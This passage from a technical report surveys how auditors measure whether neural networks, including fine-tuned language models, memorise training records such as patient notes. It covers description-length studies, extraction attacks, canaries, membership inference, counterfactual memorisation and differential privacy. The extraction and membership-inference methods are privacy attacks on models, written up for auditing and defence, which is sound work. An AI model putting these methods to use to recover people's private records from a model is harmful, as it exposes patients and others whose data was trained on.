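Zhou and colleagues then pruned each network, setting more and more of its weights to zero, and checked how many training labels it still got right. Every network could lose half its weights with essentially no drop in training accuracy, even when all its labels were random. Beyond that point, networks trained on a larger share of random labels lost accuracy faster.

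The paper concludes that overfitting increases the number of bits needed to describe a network, but this experiment plotted training accuracy against sparsity, the share of weights set to zero, and did not count bits. Lower sparsity plausibly means more bits. In a format that lists the positions of the nonzero weights and a codebook index for each, every additional nonzero weight lengthens both lists when sparsity is above 50%. A network that has to keep more weights therefore has a longer description, provided the codebook is the same. But Zhou and colleagues did not round the weights of these networks, and a network with more nonzero weights might tolerate coarser rounding and so need fewer bits per weight.

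The result also depends on how far the researcher prunes. Pruning to only 50% sparsity would have shown no difference between a network trained on true labels and one trained entirely on random ones. The paper doesn't estimate how many extra bits each false label adds, so it doesn't establish how few memorised labels the method could detect.

False labels are also an easy case for a description-length test, because each one takes as many bits to encode as a random label can. If 10% of the 40,000 labels are random, memorising them takes at least 13,300 bits. The template text in patient notes takes far fewer bits per word. Zhou and colleagues also judged the pruned networks by their accuracy on the training labels, which the hospital's auditor would not have.

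### Training with a charge for every bit

An experiment by Blier and Ollivier seems at first to contradict the claim. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Ordinary training can make this network fit random labels, but they used variational training, which minimises the bits-back code length of the weights plus the code length of the labels given those weights.

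Sending the 60,000 labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits. With true labels, the total description length fell below that figure, and the weights accounted for half of the total. When the labels were random, the total settled at about 199,000 bits, the same as guessing, and the weights contained no information.

Under this objective, memorising a random label saves 3.32 bits in the description of the labels but adds at least as many to the description of the weights, so training leaves the weights close to the prior. Because the network never overfitted, its zero-bit description is no evidence about networks that do. If ordinary training had made the network fit all the random labels, its description would have needed about 199,000 bits.

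The experiment supports the idea that penalising description length during training can prevent memorisation, but the penalty has drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, the best variational code took 89,000 bits, about twice as many as the prequential code, and the network that achieved it was much less accurate than an ordinary one. An auditor who receives a finished model also can't assume that its developer trained it this way.

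### Memorising first and generalising later

Some networks memorise their training data and learn the general rule only much later, which is called grokking. Researchers can therefore compare a memorising network with a generalising one from the same training run, with the same architecture and data.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers, with one or two layers, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, where numbers start again from zero after 112. Each operation had a dataset of 12,769 equations. The networks trained on 20% of the equations for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. A lookup table of the training answers would take about 17,400 bits at 20% and 26,100 bits at 30%. A program that implements the rule would be much shorter.

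To estimate each network's lossy description length, the researchers used an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, a product of smaller matrices, wherever this saves numbers. A setting τ controls how much detail the approximation keeps.
2. Round all the numbers to multiples of a step size Δ.
3. Reject the result if the loss has changed by more than the tolerance ε.
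4. Otherwise, compress the rounded numbers with bzip2 and record the size.

A search procedure chooses the next values of τ and Δ based on the sizes found so far, and the smallest size is the estimate.

In networks trained with regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex weights, the complexity estimate rose while the networks memorised the training equations, peaked, and then fell as they began to get the test equations right. Networks without regularisation also became more complex as they memorised, but they never generalised, and their complexity stayed high.

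The researchers' own regulariser weakens the comparison between regularised and unregularised networks. It adds noise to the weights during training and penalises matrices that need a high rank. The algorithm removes these same two kinds of detail, so it should compress the regularised networks more easily whether or not they have memorised anything. The rise and fall of complexity within one run is better evidence because the regulariser is the same throughout, but the regulariser may still be driving both the fall in complexity and the move to the general rule.

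Detecting the pattern also depends on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, they got an almost flat line, with only a slight dip when the regularised networks generalised. Rounding without the low-rank step gave estimates about twice as large as the full algorithm's, and did not show the rise and fall in some of the networks trained with weight decay, a standard regulariser that pulls weights towards zero. An auditor with a weak compressor could therefore conclude that memorising had made no difference to the description length.

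The tolerance ε, which DeMoss and colleagues set to 1 for these plots, also matters. If they measured average loss in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, random guessing among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7, so a tolerance of 1 would let the compressed network be considerably worse than the original.

### Overfitting on true labels

Experiments with random labels and modular arithmetic are very different from ordinary overfitting, where a network trains on correct data for too long or with too few constraints. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, observed this kind of overfitting with a measure they call Quantized Block Decomposition (QuBD).

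QuBD rounds each weight to an integer with a fixed number of bits, such as eight. It then separates the bits into planes by position, with the leading bit of every weight in the first plane, the second bit in the second plane, and so on. It divides each plane into blocks of four by four bits and looks up the complexity of each block in a table.

Earlier researchers made the table by running an enormous number of tiny programs and counting how often each pattern came out. A pattern's complexity is −log<sub>2</sub> of its frequency, so patterns that many programs print count as simple. QuBD adds up the complexities of the different blocks in a plane, plus the logarithm of the number of times each block occurs. The final score is the network's total as a percentage of the total for random weights, so random weights score about 100%.

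QuBD extends the Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which works only on binary data. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) had used BDM to test whether the complexity of networks with binary weights falls as they learn. They stopped the analysis when the validation loss levelled off, because a low training loss after that point could come from memorisation, so their study has no data on overfitting.

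Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained four networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on between 100 and 40,000 clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Networks trained on more images were more accurate and had lower QuBD scores. The largest network's score fell to about 5% of its starting value. Neither the general-purpose compressor gzip nor BDM, applied to a binary version of the weights, showed a meaningful relation to accuracy.

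Besides better generalisation, a larger number of weight updates may help explain the lower scores. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe runs of 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 pictures. With these settings, a network with 100 training pictures receives 100 updates, while one with 40,000 receives about 31,000. The network with fewer updates stays much closer to its random starting weights, which score 100%, and weight decay has less time to shrink them. A high score can therefore mean that training hardly changed the weights.

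In a longer run on Fashion-MNIST, of about 200 passes, the QuBD score fell as the network learned, then rose slightly as it began to overfit. The plot's axis runs from 92% to 100%, so the fall and the rise both fit within about eight percentage points. A separate check in the same paper gives a score of 95.5%, with a spread of 0.9 points between repeated runs. Differences between architectures were much larger than either figure, with the largest network scoring 5%.

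The researchers also repeated a grokking experiment, with addition modulo 97. QuBD stayed high while the network memorised and fell when it generalised, whereas DeMoss and colleagues saw their measure rise during memorisation. The results probably differ because the two measures treat an untrained network differently. The lossy compression used by DeMoss and colleagues can discard nearly all of the network's weights, because its predictions are no better than guesses. QuBD gives the same random weights the highest score, so it can hardly rise during memorisation.

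QuBD records which blocks occur in the weights and how often, but not where they go. The weights can't be rebuilt from that information, so QuBD is not a description length in the strict sense. In the largest network, each bit plane has about 856,000 blocks and only 65,536 possible patterns, an average of about 13 blocks per pattern. For a pattern that occurs 13 times, QuBD adds log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.7 bits, for the repetitions, but recording the positions of the copies would take many more. The rise in QuBD during overfitting is evidence that the weights became less regular, but it doesn't measure how many bits the network had stored about its training pictures.

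### Regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues studied overfitting across hundreds of networks trained on true labels. Their measure was the regret of the prequential code, which their theorem relates to the average description length of the trained weights. In full, the theorem has two terms on the right:

average regret ≥ *I*(labels; weights | inputs) + KL(true label probabilities ‖ prequential predictions).

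The mutual information *I* is the description length of the weights after bits-back coding recovers the bits that came from random choices in training. The KL divergence is the number of extra bits the prequential code uses because the partly trained networks predict the labels imperfectly.

To prove the theorem, let *P* be the true probability of the training labels given the inputs, *Q* the probability from the prequential predictions, and *T* the probability that an observer would give the labels after seeing the inputs and the final weights. The theorem's condition is that the final network gives the labels a probability of at least *T*. The regret is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the final network's probability to *Q*, so it is at least log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*Q*), which equals log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*P*) + log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*Q*). On average, the first term is the mutual information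 and the second is the KL divergence.

Because of the KL term, a large regret doesn't necessarily mean that the weights contain much information. A network that is slow to learn a simple rule predicts badly for much of the run, and each bad prediction adds to the regret.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 540 residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on subsets of 15,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. They varied the depth, batch size and strength of weight decay, and calculated correlations for the networks whose training accuracy exceeded 85%. The Pearson correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An existing estimate of the mutual information between the training set and the weights correlated much more weakly with the gap, at 0.25 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues attribute this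 to the difficulty of estimating mutual information for so many weights.

The researchers also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and again found correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. All three were small networks trained with very strong weight decay, which kept their training accuracy below 25%, so the theorem's condition did not hold.

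These correlations are high partly because of how the regret is defined. Both the regret per example and the generalisation gap are an average loss on unseen data minus the final training loss. The regret uses training examples that the network has not yet been trained on, and the gap uses test examples. In these experiments the last block contained about an eighth of the examples, so the code predicted many of the labels with a network that had been trained on most of the training set. A strong correlation would therefore be expected even if the regret were a poor guide to the length of the weights' description.

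The experiment shows that the regret measures overfitting on true labels, across networks with different sizes and training settings. But anyone who has the training data and some fresh examples can measure the generalisation gap directly.

### The five studies compared

The evidence that overfitting lengthens the description comes from image classifiers and small networks that do arithmetic. None of the five studies used medical notes or other sensitive records. Only Bakhtiarifard and colleagues included a large language model, Pythia-1B, and their checkpoints covered just one pass through its training data, which did not reach overfitting. Urdshals and colleagues also compressed Pythia models, but to study how model complexity develops during training.

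| Study | Model | Data | How overfitting was produced | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-56 | 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Random labels for a varying share of the pictures | Training accuracy after pruning | No difference up to 50% sparsity; beyond it, networks with more random labels lost accuracy faster |
| Blier and Ollivier | Network with three hidden layers | MNIST | Random labels, but variational training prevented overfitting | Bits-back cost of the weights | Half of the total cost with true labels, zero with random labels |
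| DeMoss and colleagues | Transformers with one or two layers | Arithmetic modulo 113 | Training on 20% or 30% of the equations | Compressed size within a loss tolerance | Rise during memorisation, fall during generalisation |
| Bakhtiarifard and colleagues | Fully connected network | Fashion-MNIST | Long training on true labels | QuBD score | Fall during learning, then a rise of at most about eight percentage points |
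| Yang and colleagues | 540 and 99 residual networks | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | True labels, with varied network sizes and training settings | Prequential regret | Correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation gap |

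## How auditors test whether a record was memorised

The studies of overfitting compared whole networks, so they can't show whether a network has stored a particular patient's note. Researchers have five tests for that, all based on the model's outputs. Nearly all require the tester to already have the record or to have planted it in the training data.

### Extraction

To test for extraction, an auditor gives the model the opening of a record (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the rest (the suffix). Both are often 50 tokens long. In the basic version, the model always outputs the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and only an exact match counts. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, an early language model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the work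 that followed. Researchers extracted more training data from larger models, and passages that occurred more often in that data were more likely to be extracted. They also reconstructed some books almost completely from models with public weights.

Greedy decoding misses some memorised records, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Suppose a record's suffix has 50 tokens, and a model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99 each. It gives the remaining token 0.40 and a wrong token in the same position 0.45. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token because it is more probable, so it never reproduces the record. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it reproduces the record in about 24% of attempts.

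Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures this chance. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, write it as a product over the suffix:

*p* = Π Pr(token | prefix and earlier suffix tokens).

The auditor can calculate *p* by running the known text through the model once. The chance that the model generates the suffix at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The suffix's code length is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a higher *p* means a shorter code.

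Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model can sometimes complete a passage it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 from articles written later. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been predictions rather than memorised text. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

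They also give a procedure for choosing how high *p* must be:

1. Calculate *p* for *N* control records that the model can't have seen and that resemble the suspected record in source, format and length.
2. Choose a false positive rate α, and let *K* be α(*N* + 1), rounded down.
3. Count the suspected record as memorised only if its *p* is above the *K*th highest value among the controls.

With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, *K* is 5. If the suspected record were another unseen record, it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks, so its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5/5,001.

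A record can pass this test and still be impossible to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, with a later novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher *p* than anything the later novel's own text reached. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The thresholds for the books they tested lay between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>, and a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. (Comparing one book with one other gives no false positive rate, so these results are less firmly calibrated than those for Wikipedia.)

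A positive result against well-matched controls is strong evidence that the model trained on the record, or a near copy, and retained some of it. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a different prompt might have revealed memorisation.

### Canaries and exposure

A developer who can add records to the training data doesn't need to know which real ones are sensitive. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed planting canaries, made-up records that each contain a random secret. After training, the developer ranks every secret that could have filled the same place by the probability the model gives it. If *R* is the set of possible secrets, then

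exposure = log<sub>2</sub>|*R*| − log<sub>2</sub>(rank).

A random nine-digit number has 10<sup>9</sup> possible values, so a planted number that ranks first has the highest possible exposure, log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>9</sup>, or about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 19.9 bits, and at rank 500 million, in the middle of the list, it is 1 bit.

In one experiment, the canary was "The random number is 281265017" and the model was a small network that predicts text one character at a time. After training, the network encoded the canary in 14.63 bits. The next best candidate differed by one digit and took 18.56 bits, making it about 15 times less probable. Because the canary ranked first, its exposure was the maximum, 29.9 bits. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the network's most probable first digit was 0.

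Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure from a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 is too small to establish an exposure much above 10 bits, because that would require showing that fewer than about one candidate in 1,000 ranks higher. For larger values, they fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated.

The same paper shows that checking for overfitting can miss memorisation. When the researchers trained on a small part of their dataset, exposure peaked after ten passes, when test loss was lowest. Exposure then fell as further training made the network worse on new text. The network had therefore already memorised the canary by the time a developer trying to avoid overfitting would have stopped training.

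High exposure shows that a model memorised a particular canary. It is only indirect evidence about real records, which may be more predictable than the canary or occur more often. The test also has to be set up before training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it unless the developer planted canaries and disclosed them.

### Membership inference

Models usually have a lower loss on their training records than on others. The simplest membership test calculates the model's loss on a record and infers that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) calls this the loss attack. But loss also depends on how predictable the record is. A note full of template text has a low loss even if the model was never trained on it, and a note about a rare disease may have a high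 loss even after training.

Comparison models can correct for this. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who in 2017 trained "shadow models" to imitate the model under test. The best-known version is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues' paper on low false positive rates. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it, the tester trains some models with the record and some without it, fits a bell curve to each group's losses on the record, and checks which curve better explains the loss of the model under test.

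For example, suppose the losses average 2.0 with the record and 2.6 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.1, the first curve is *e*<sup>3</sup> ≈ 20 times as high as the second at that point.

If only one in 1,000 candidate notes was in the training data, a ratio of 20 raises the probability that this note was included to only about 2%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that the share of LiRA's positive results that were correct fell from nearly all to a much lower level when few of the candidate records were in the training data and developers had taken standard measures against overfitting. The scores were still useful for ranking records by risk.

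Training the comparison models takes so much computation that LiRA long went untried on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied it to models with 10 million to one billion weights, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. LiRA did better than that, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. Membership is often much easier to detect after fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller and the model may see each record several times.

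A reliable positive result shows that the model trained on the record, but not that anyone could recover the record's contents from the model.

### Counterfactual memorisation

LiRA judges one released model. Counterfactual memorisation uses the same kind of comparison to measure how much a record affects the models that a training procedure produces:

mem(*x*) = average score on *x* with *x* in the training data − average score on *x* without it.

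The score can be any measure of how well the model predicts the record, such as the average probability it gives to the correct tokens. If that average is 0.62 for models trained with a patient's phone number and 0.02 for models trained without it, the phone number's counterfactual memorisation is 0.60. For a standard section heading, both averages might be 0.99, so its counterfactual memorisation would be zero.

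The auditor must be able to repeat the training with and without the record. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that querying the released model is not enough. Two training procedures can release identical models even though the record made almost all the difference to one procedure's output and none to the other's. For instance, one procedure might learn a phone number from a patient's note, while the other always produces a model that outputs that number, whatever the training data.

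In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a comparison that takes less compute because it needs only two models. They split the dataset in half and train one model on each half. For each token, they take the log-probability from the model that trained on it and subtract the log-probability from the other model. If the first model gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.01, the difference is log<sub>2</sub> 50, or 5.6 bits. The subtraction cancels out what a model can learn from either half, and using a reference model to count memorised bits relies on the same idea.

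This measure is related to overfitting. The model that saw a training record has a training loss on it, and the other model has, in effect, a test loss. The difference between these losses, averaged over whole records and random splits, is the generalisation gap. An auditor can also calculate the difference for the sensitive words alone, whereas the usual gap averages them with everything else.

### The adversarial compression ratio

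Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that is closer to description length. The tester searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a given text, changing the prompt's tokens step by step to make the text more probable. The adversarial compression ratio is

number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt found.

A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation, because the prompt and the model together then act as a compressed copy of the text. Auditors need the text and enough access to the model to run the search, but not the training data or any comparison models.

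Cooper and colleagues showed that a model can pass this test on text it never saw. Using Llama 2 13B, they found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. That ratio was 1.05. (They counted a prompt as successful if the model gave the text an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. The original software's stricter-looking check had accepted prompts that did not actually produce the text.)

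Part of the problem may be that the ratio counts tokens instead of bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits, and a 22-token prompt can carry about 330. An ordinary English sentence of 23 tokens usually takes far fewer bits to encode with a language model. The prompt can therefore contain most of the information in the text, and the prompt for Brunson's remark reused several of the remark's words. Auditors need a matched text from outside the training data here as well.

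### What makes fine-tuned models memorise

Repetition has a large effect on memorisation, but the size of the effect depends on the model. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion weights. Each of these secrets appeared between one and 50 times. The researchers then prompted each model with the text before a secret and checked whether the model produced the secret.

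After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the secrets it had seen five times, 64.4% of those it had seen ten times and 94.7% of those it had seen 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none at ten repetitions, 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50. Because each repetition level used different secrets, the researchers also retrained Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 secrets at every level. The average extraction rate rose from zero at one repetition to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

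Repetition matters much less if the model can copy the secret from its input during training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' queries and include a four-digit reference code in its answer. They always hid the code during testing. The highest possible exposure was log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Median exposure was below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions when the training queries contained the code, but it reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the researchers blanked the code out of those queries.

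A hospital that trains a model to predict every word of its notes would often be in the riskier situation. When a phone number first occurs in a note, the model can't work it out from the preceding text, so it can improve its prediction only by memorising the number.

The result for a canary also depends on when it appears in training and what else is in the data. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), eight repetitions in the first fifth of training gave a median exposure of 3.7 bits, while eight in the last fifth gave the maximum of 13.3 bits. Canaries repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all canaries were repeated equally often, but reached the maximum when others were repeated more. Low exposure in a canary test therefore doesn't show how many times a real record can safely be repeated.

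Long training also increases the risk of memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented job applications and clinical cases, and on student essays containing personal details. Validation loss, the average loss on held-out data, is used to decide when to stop training. Memorisation of the sensitive passages kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss. Stopping at that minimum prevented much of the memorisation, but not all. Rare personal details have little influence on the average, so the best stopping point for the whole dataset can come too late to prevent their memorisation.

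Researchers also tested what happens when a private value follows a rule. Each job applicant had a number determined by other details in the file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model linked each number to the applicant's name instead. These two results match the contrast between a short rule and a lookup table, but in realistic documents.

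### What differential privacy limits

A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding, removing or changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, achieves a version of this guarantee by limiting each example's influence on a training step (clipping) and then adding random noise.

Che and colleagues worked out what the guarantee implies for two of the tests. Let *P* be the probability of some outcome when the record is in the training data, and *Q* its probability when the record is absent. The guarantee requires both *P* ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup>*Q* and 1 − *Q* ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup>(1 − *P*). The difference *P* − *Q* is largest when both hold with equality, which gives *Q* = 1/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1) and *P* = *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1). For any score between 0 and 1, therefore,

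counterfactual memorisation ≤ (*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

The limit on extraction also depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Let κ be the best chance of guessing it in *m* tries without the model's help, for someone who knows the prefix and all the other training records. Then

probability of extraction in *m* tries ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup>κ.

(When this exceeds 1, a second bound applies, 1 − *e*<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − κ). The version of the guarantee that DP-SGD provides also adds a small probability δ.)

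With ε = 5, the limit on counterfactual memorisation is 0.987, which rules out almost nothing. The limit on extracting a secret in one guess is 148 in a billion for a random nine-digit number and about 1.5% for a four-digit code. For a diagnosis that one patient in ten has, it is 99.4%, so the guarantee barely restricts extraction.

Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD with ε = 5 on their four models. The table gives the smallest number of repetitions tested at which at least half of the secrets could be extracted.

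| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

DP-SGD prevented all 9,600 attempted extractions, including those of secrets repeated 50 times. The formal guarantee covers one training example, so it doesn't explain the result for secrets repeated many times. For a secret that appears *k* times, ε in the extraction bound becomes *k*ε. With ε = 5 and a random ten-digit phone number, the bound on the probability of extraction exceeds 1 at five repetitions and so rules nothing out. The result at high repetition is therefore evidence only about the attacks that the researchers tried. DP-SGD also reduced Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a standard test of logical inference to 47.4%, compared with 80.7%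 with clipping alone.

Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but that guarantee doesn't cover data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the secrets repeated 50 times.

### Memorisation without extraction, and the reverse

Che and colleagues also prove that a high or low value of counterfactual memorisation, measured with the usual loss-based scores, doesn't determine whether a secret can be extracted.

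A model can memorise a secret that is still hard to extract. Suppose the secret has ten tokens, and at each position the model gives a probability of 1/4 to the correct token and 1/4 to each of three decoys. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an untrained model might have given the correct token 1/50,000, so any loss-based score shows strong memorisation. But the trained model gives equal probability to 4<sup>10</sup> sequences, about a million, and nothing in it distinguishes the real one, so even someone with all the weights has only a one-in-a-million chance with each guess.

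The researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-410M, on data designed to produce this pattern with 256 possible sequences. A loss-based test separated the secrets perfectly from unseen text, but 16 guesses found the secret in only one of 16 trials. It is unknown whether ordinary training data can produce the same pattern.

Conversely, they proved that a model can contain a fully recoverable secret that loss-based scores don't detect, and showed that standard audits can miss such leaks in real language models.

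Results from ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that membership scores predict extraction poorly. In some of Noor and colleagues' models, a recent membership test distinguished training records from others with an AUC above 0.96. Across their ordinary and clipped runs, the same test predicted which training secrets could be extracted with an AUC of 0.54. Exposure predicted extraction somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.69.

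The two can be more closely related in other kinds of model. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next. Using measures designed for location data, they found that the more strongly a model had memorised someone's movements, the fewer attempts it took to reconstruct them.

### Guessable records, repeated phrases and paraphrases

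A model can often guess a common condition such as high blood pressure, just as Stibbe and colleagues' model produced depression diagnoses for patients outside its training data. Che and colleagues measured the effect of guessing with canaries that varied in how hard they were to guess. For a model trained with ε = 4, they calculated that extracting a secret counted as evidence against the privacy guarantee, at their chosen risk level, only if the secret had at least 9.09 bits of unpredictability. Guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below that threshold and none of the 39 above it.

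Exposure can mislead in the same way if the alternatives are less plausible than the real record. Random sequences of places make unrealistic journeys, so a movement model will rank almost any real journey above them. Kouam and colleagues therefore compared each person's route with the routes of other people with similar habits. Even against these alternatives, up to 85% of the training routes showed strong signs of memorisation in some settings. Counterfactual memorisation needs no such adjustment for guessable records, because models trained without the record guess it just as well.

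Repeated phrases cause a different problem. A model can output a hospital's standard consent wording because thousands of notes contain it, and this reveals nothing about any patient. One response is to count how many training examples contain the text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) repeats a definition under which a text is *k*-eidetic memorised if it can be extracted and appears in at most *k* training examples. Low values of *k* are more worrying because a text that occurs in very few documents is more likely to be private.

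But a patient's phone number might appear in 50 of that patient's own notes, which would give it a *k* of 50, like a minor template phrase. Its counterfactual memorisation could also be close to zero if the auditor removed only one note, because the model would still learn the number from the other 49. To measure what the model has stored about the patient, the auditor has to remove all of the patient's notes together. For the same reason, someone using the two-halves method should keep each patient's notes in the same half.

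Tests that look for exact wording miss paraphrases. If a note contains "patient is HIV positive" and the model outputs that the patient "has been living with HIV", the model has disclosed the fact without reproducing the record. Allowing small differences helps only a little, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word. When Cooper and colleagues accepted up to five token edits in a 50-token passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* rose from 12.3% to 18.7%.

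A better test is to prompt the model for the fact directly. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached an invented patient identifier to each clinical case and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then checked how strongly each model favoured the right diagnosis when given only the identifier. An auditor could extend this method by accepting any answer with the same meaning, but someone would then have to judge which answers qualify.

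The result also depends on which records are left out of the comparison model's training data. If two notes state the same diagnosis in different words, a model trained without one can still learn the diagnosis from the other, so a test on the omitted note alone would find little memorisation. Under Che and colleagues' extraction bound, such a secret counts as easy to guess, because the guesser is assumed to know the rest of the training data. That is reasonable for measuring what one record contributed, but the patient's diagnosis is just as exposed. To audit the fact itself, auditors need a comparison model trained without any record that states it, in whatever words.

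## Separating bits about records from bits about general patterns

A comparison model lets an auditor test one fact or record at a time, whereas a description length is a single total for everything the audited model has learned. The hospital's model needs bits for medical vocabulary, the layout of a discharge letter and individual patients' phone numbers, and the total doesn't show how many each takes. To use the total as evidence of memorisation, the auditor needs a way to separate the bits about records from those about general patterns.

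### Two definitions of unintended memorisation

The most direct attempt comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* Let *X* be the training data, drawn at random from some source, *M* the trained model, and *G* complete knowledge of the source. The model's total information about the data is the mutual information

*I*(*X*;*M*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*M*).

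Much of this is harmless, because anyone who knows how doctors write can already predict a good part of a medical note. Unintended memorisation is what the model adds for someone who has that knowledge:

*I*(*X*;*M*|*G*) = *H*(*X*|*G*) − *H*(*X*|*G*,*M*).

Morris and colleagues count the rest, *I*(*X*;*M*) − *I*(*X*;*M*|*G*), as generalisation.

Entropies are averages, but an auditor has one model and perhaps one note. The paper therefore gives a second definition that uses Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. For a particular record *x*, trained model *m* and reference model *g*, which stands in for knowledge of the source, the unintended memorisation is

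*K*(*x*|*g*) − *K*(*x*|*g*,*m*).

Suppose a note takes 1,500 bits to describe without any model and 333 bits with a reference model of medical writing. If adding the hospital's model reduces this to 300 bits, the unintended memorisation is 33 bits, about the information in a random ten-digit phone number.

Unintended memorisation is measured in bits about the data given the model, not bits of the model itself. Its average can't exceed the average description length of the model, and is usually far smaller. The same limit applies to the mutual information between a training set and the weights. If the model of Ronaghi and colleagues had memorised 33 bits from each of its 378,035 notes, the total would be 12.5 million bits. Its nine billion weights take up 144 billion bits at 16 bits each, more than 10,000 times as many.

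Adding up the figures for separate records can also overstate the unintended memorisation of the whole dataset. This can't happen if the records are independent. But if 50 notes contain the same phone number, the sum counts it 50 times, although the model has to store it only once.

### The estimate from two likelihoods

Since nobody can compute *K*, Morris and colleagues replace it with code lengths from the models' predictions. The reference model encodes the record in −log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) bits. Someone with both models can use whichever predicts the record better, which takes −log<sub>2</sub> of the larger probability. Subtracting the second length from the first gives

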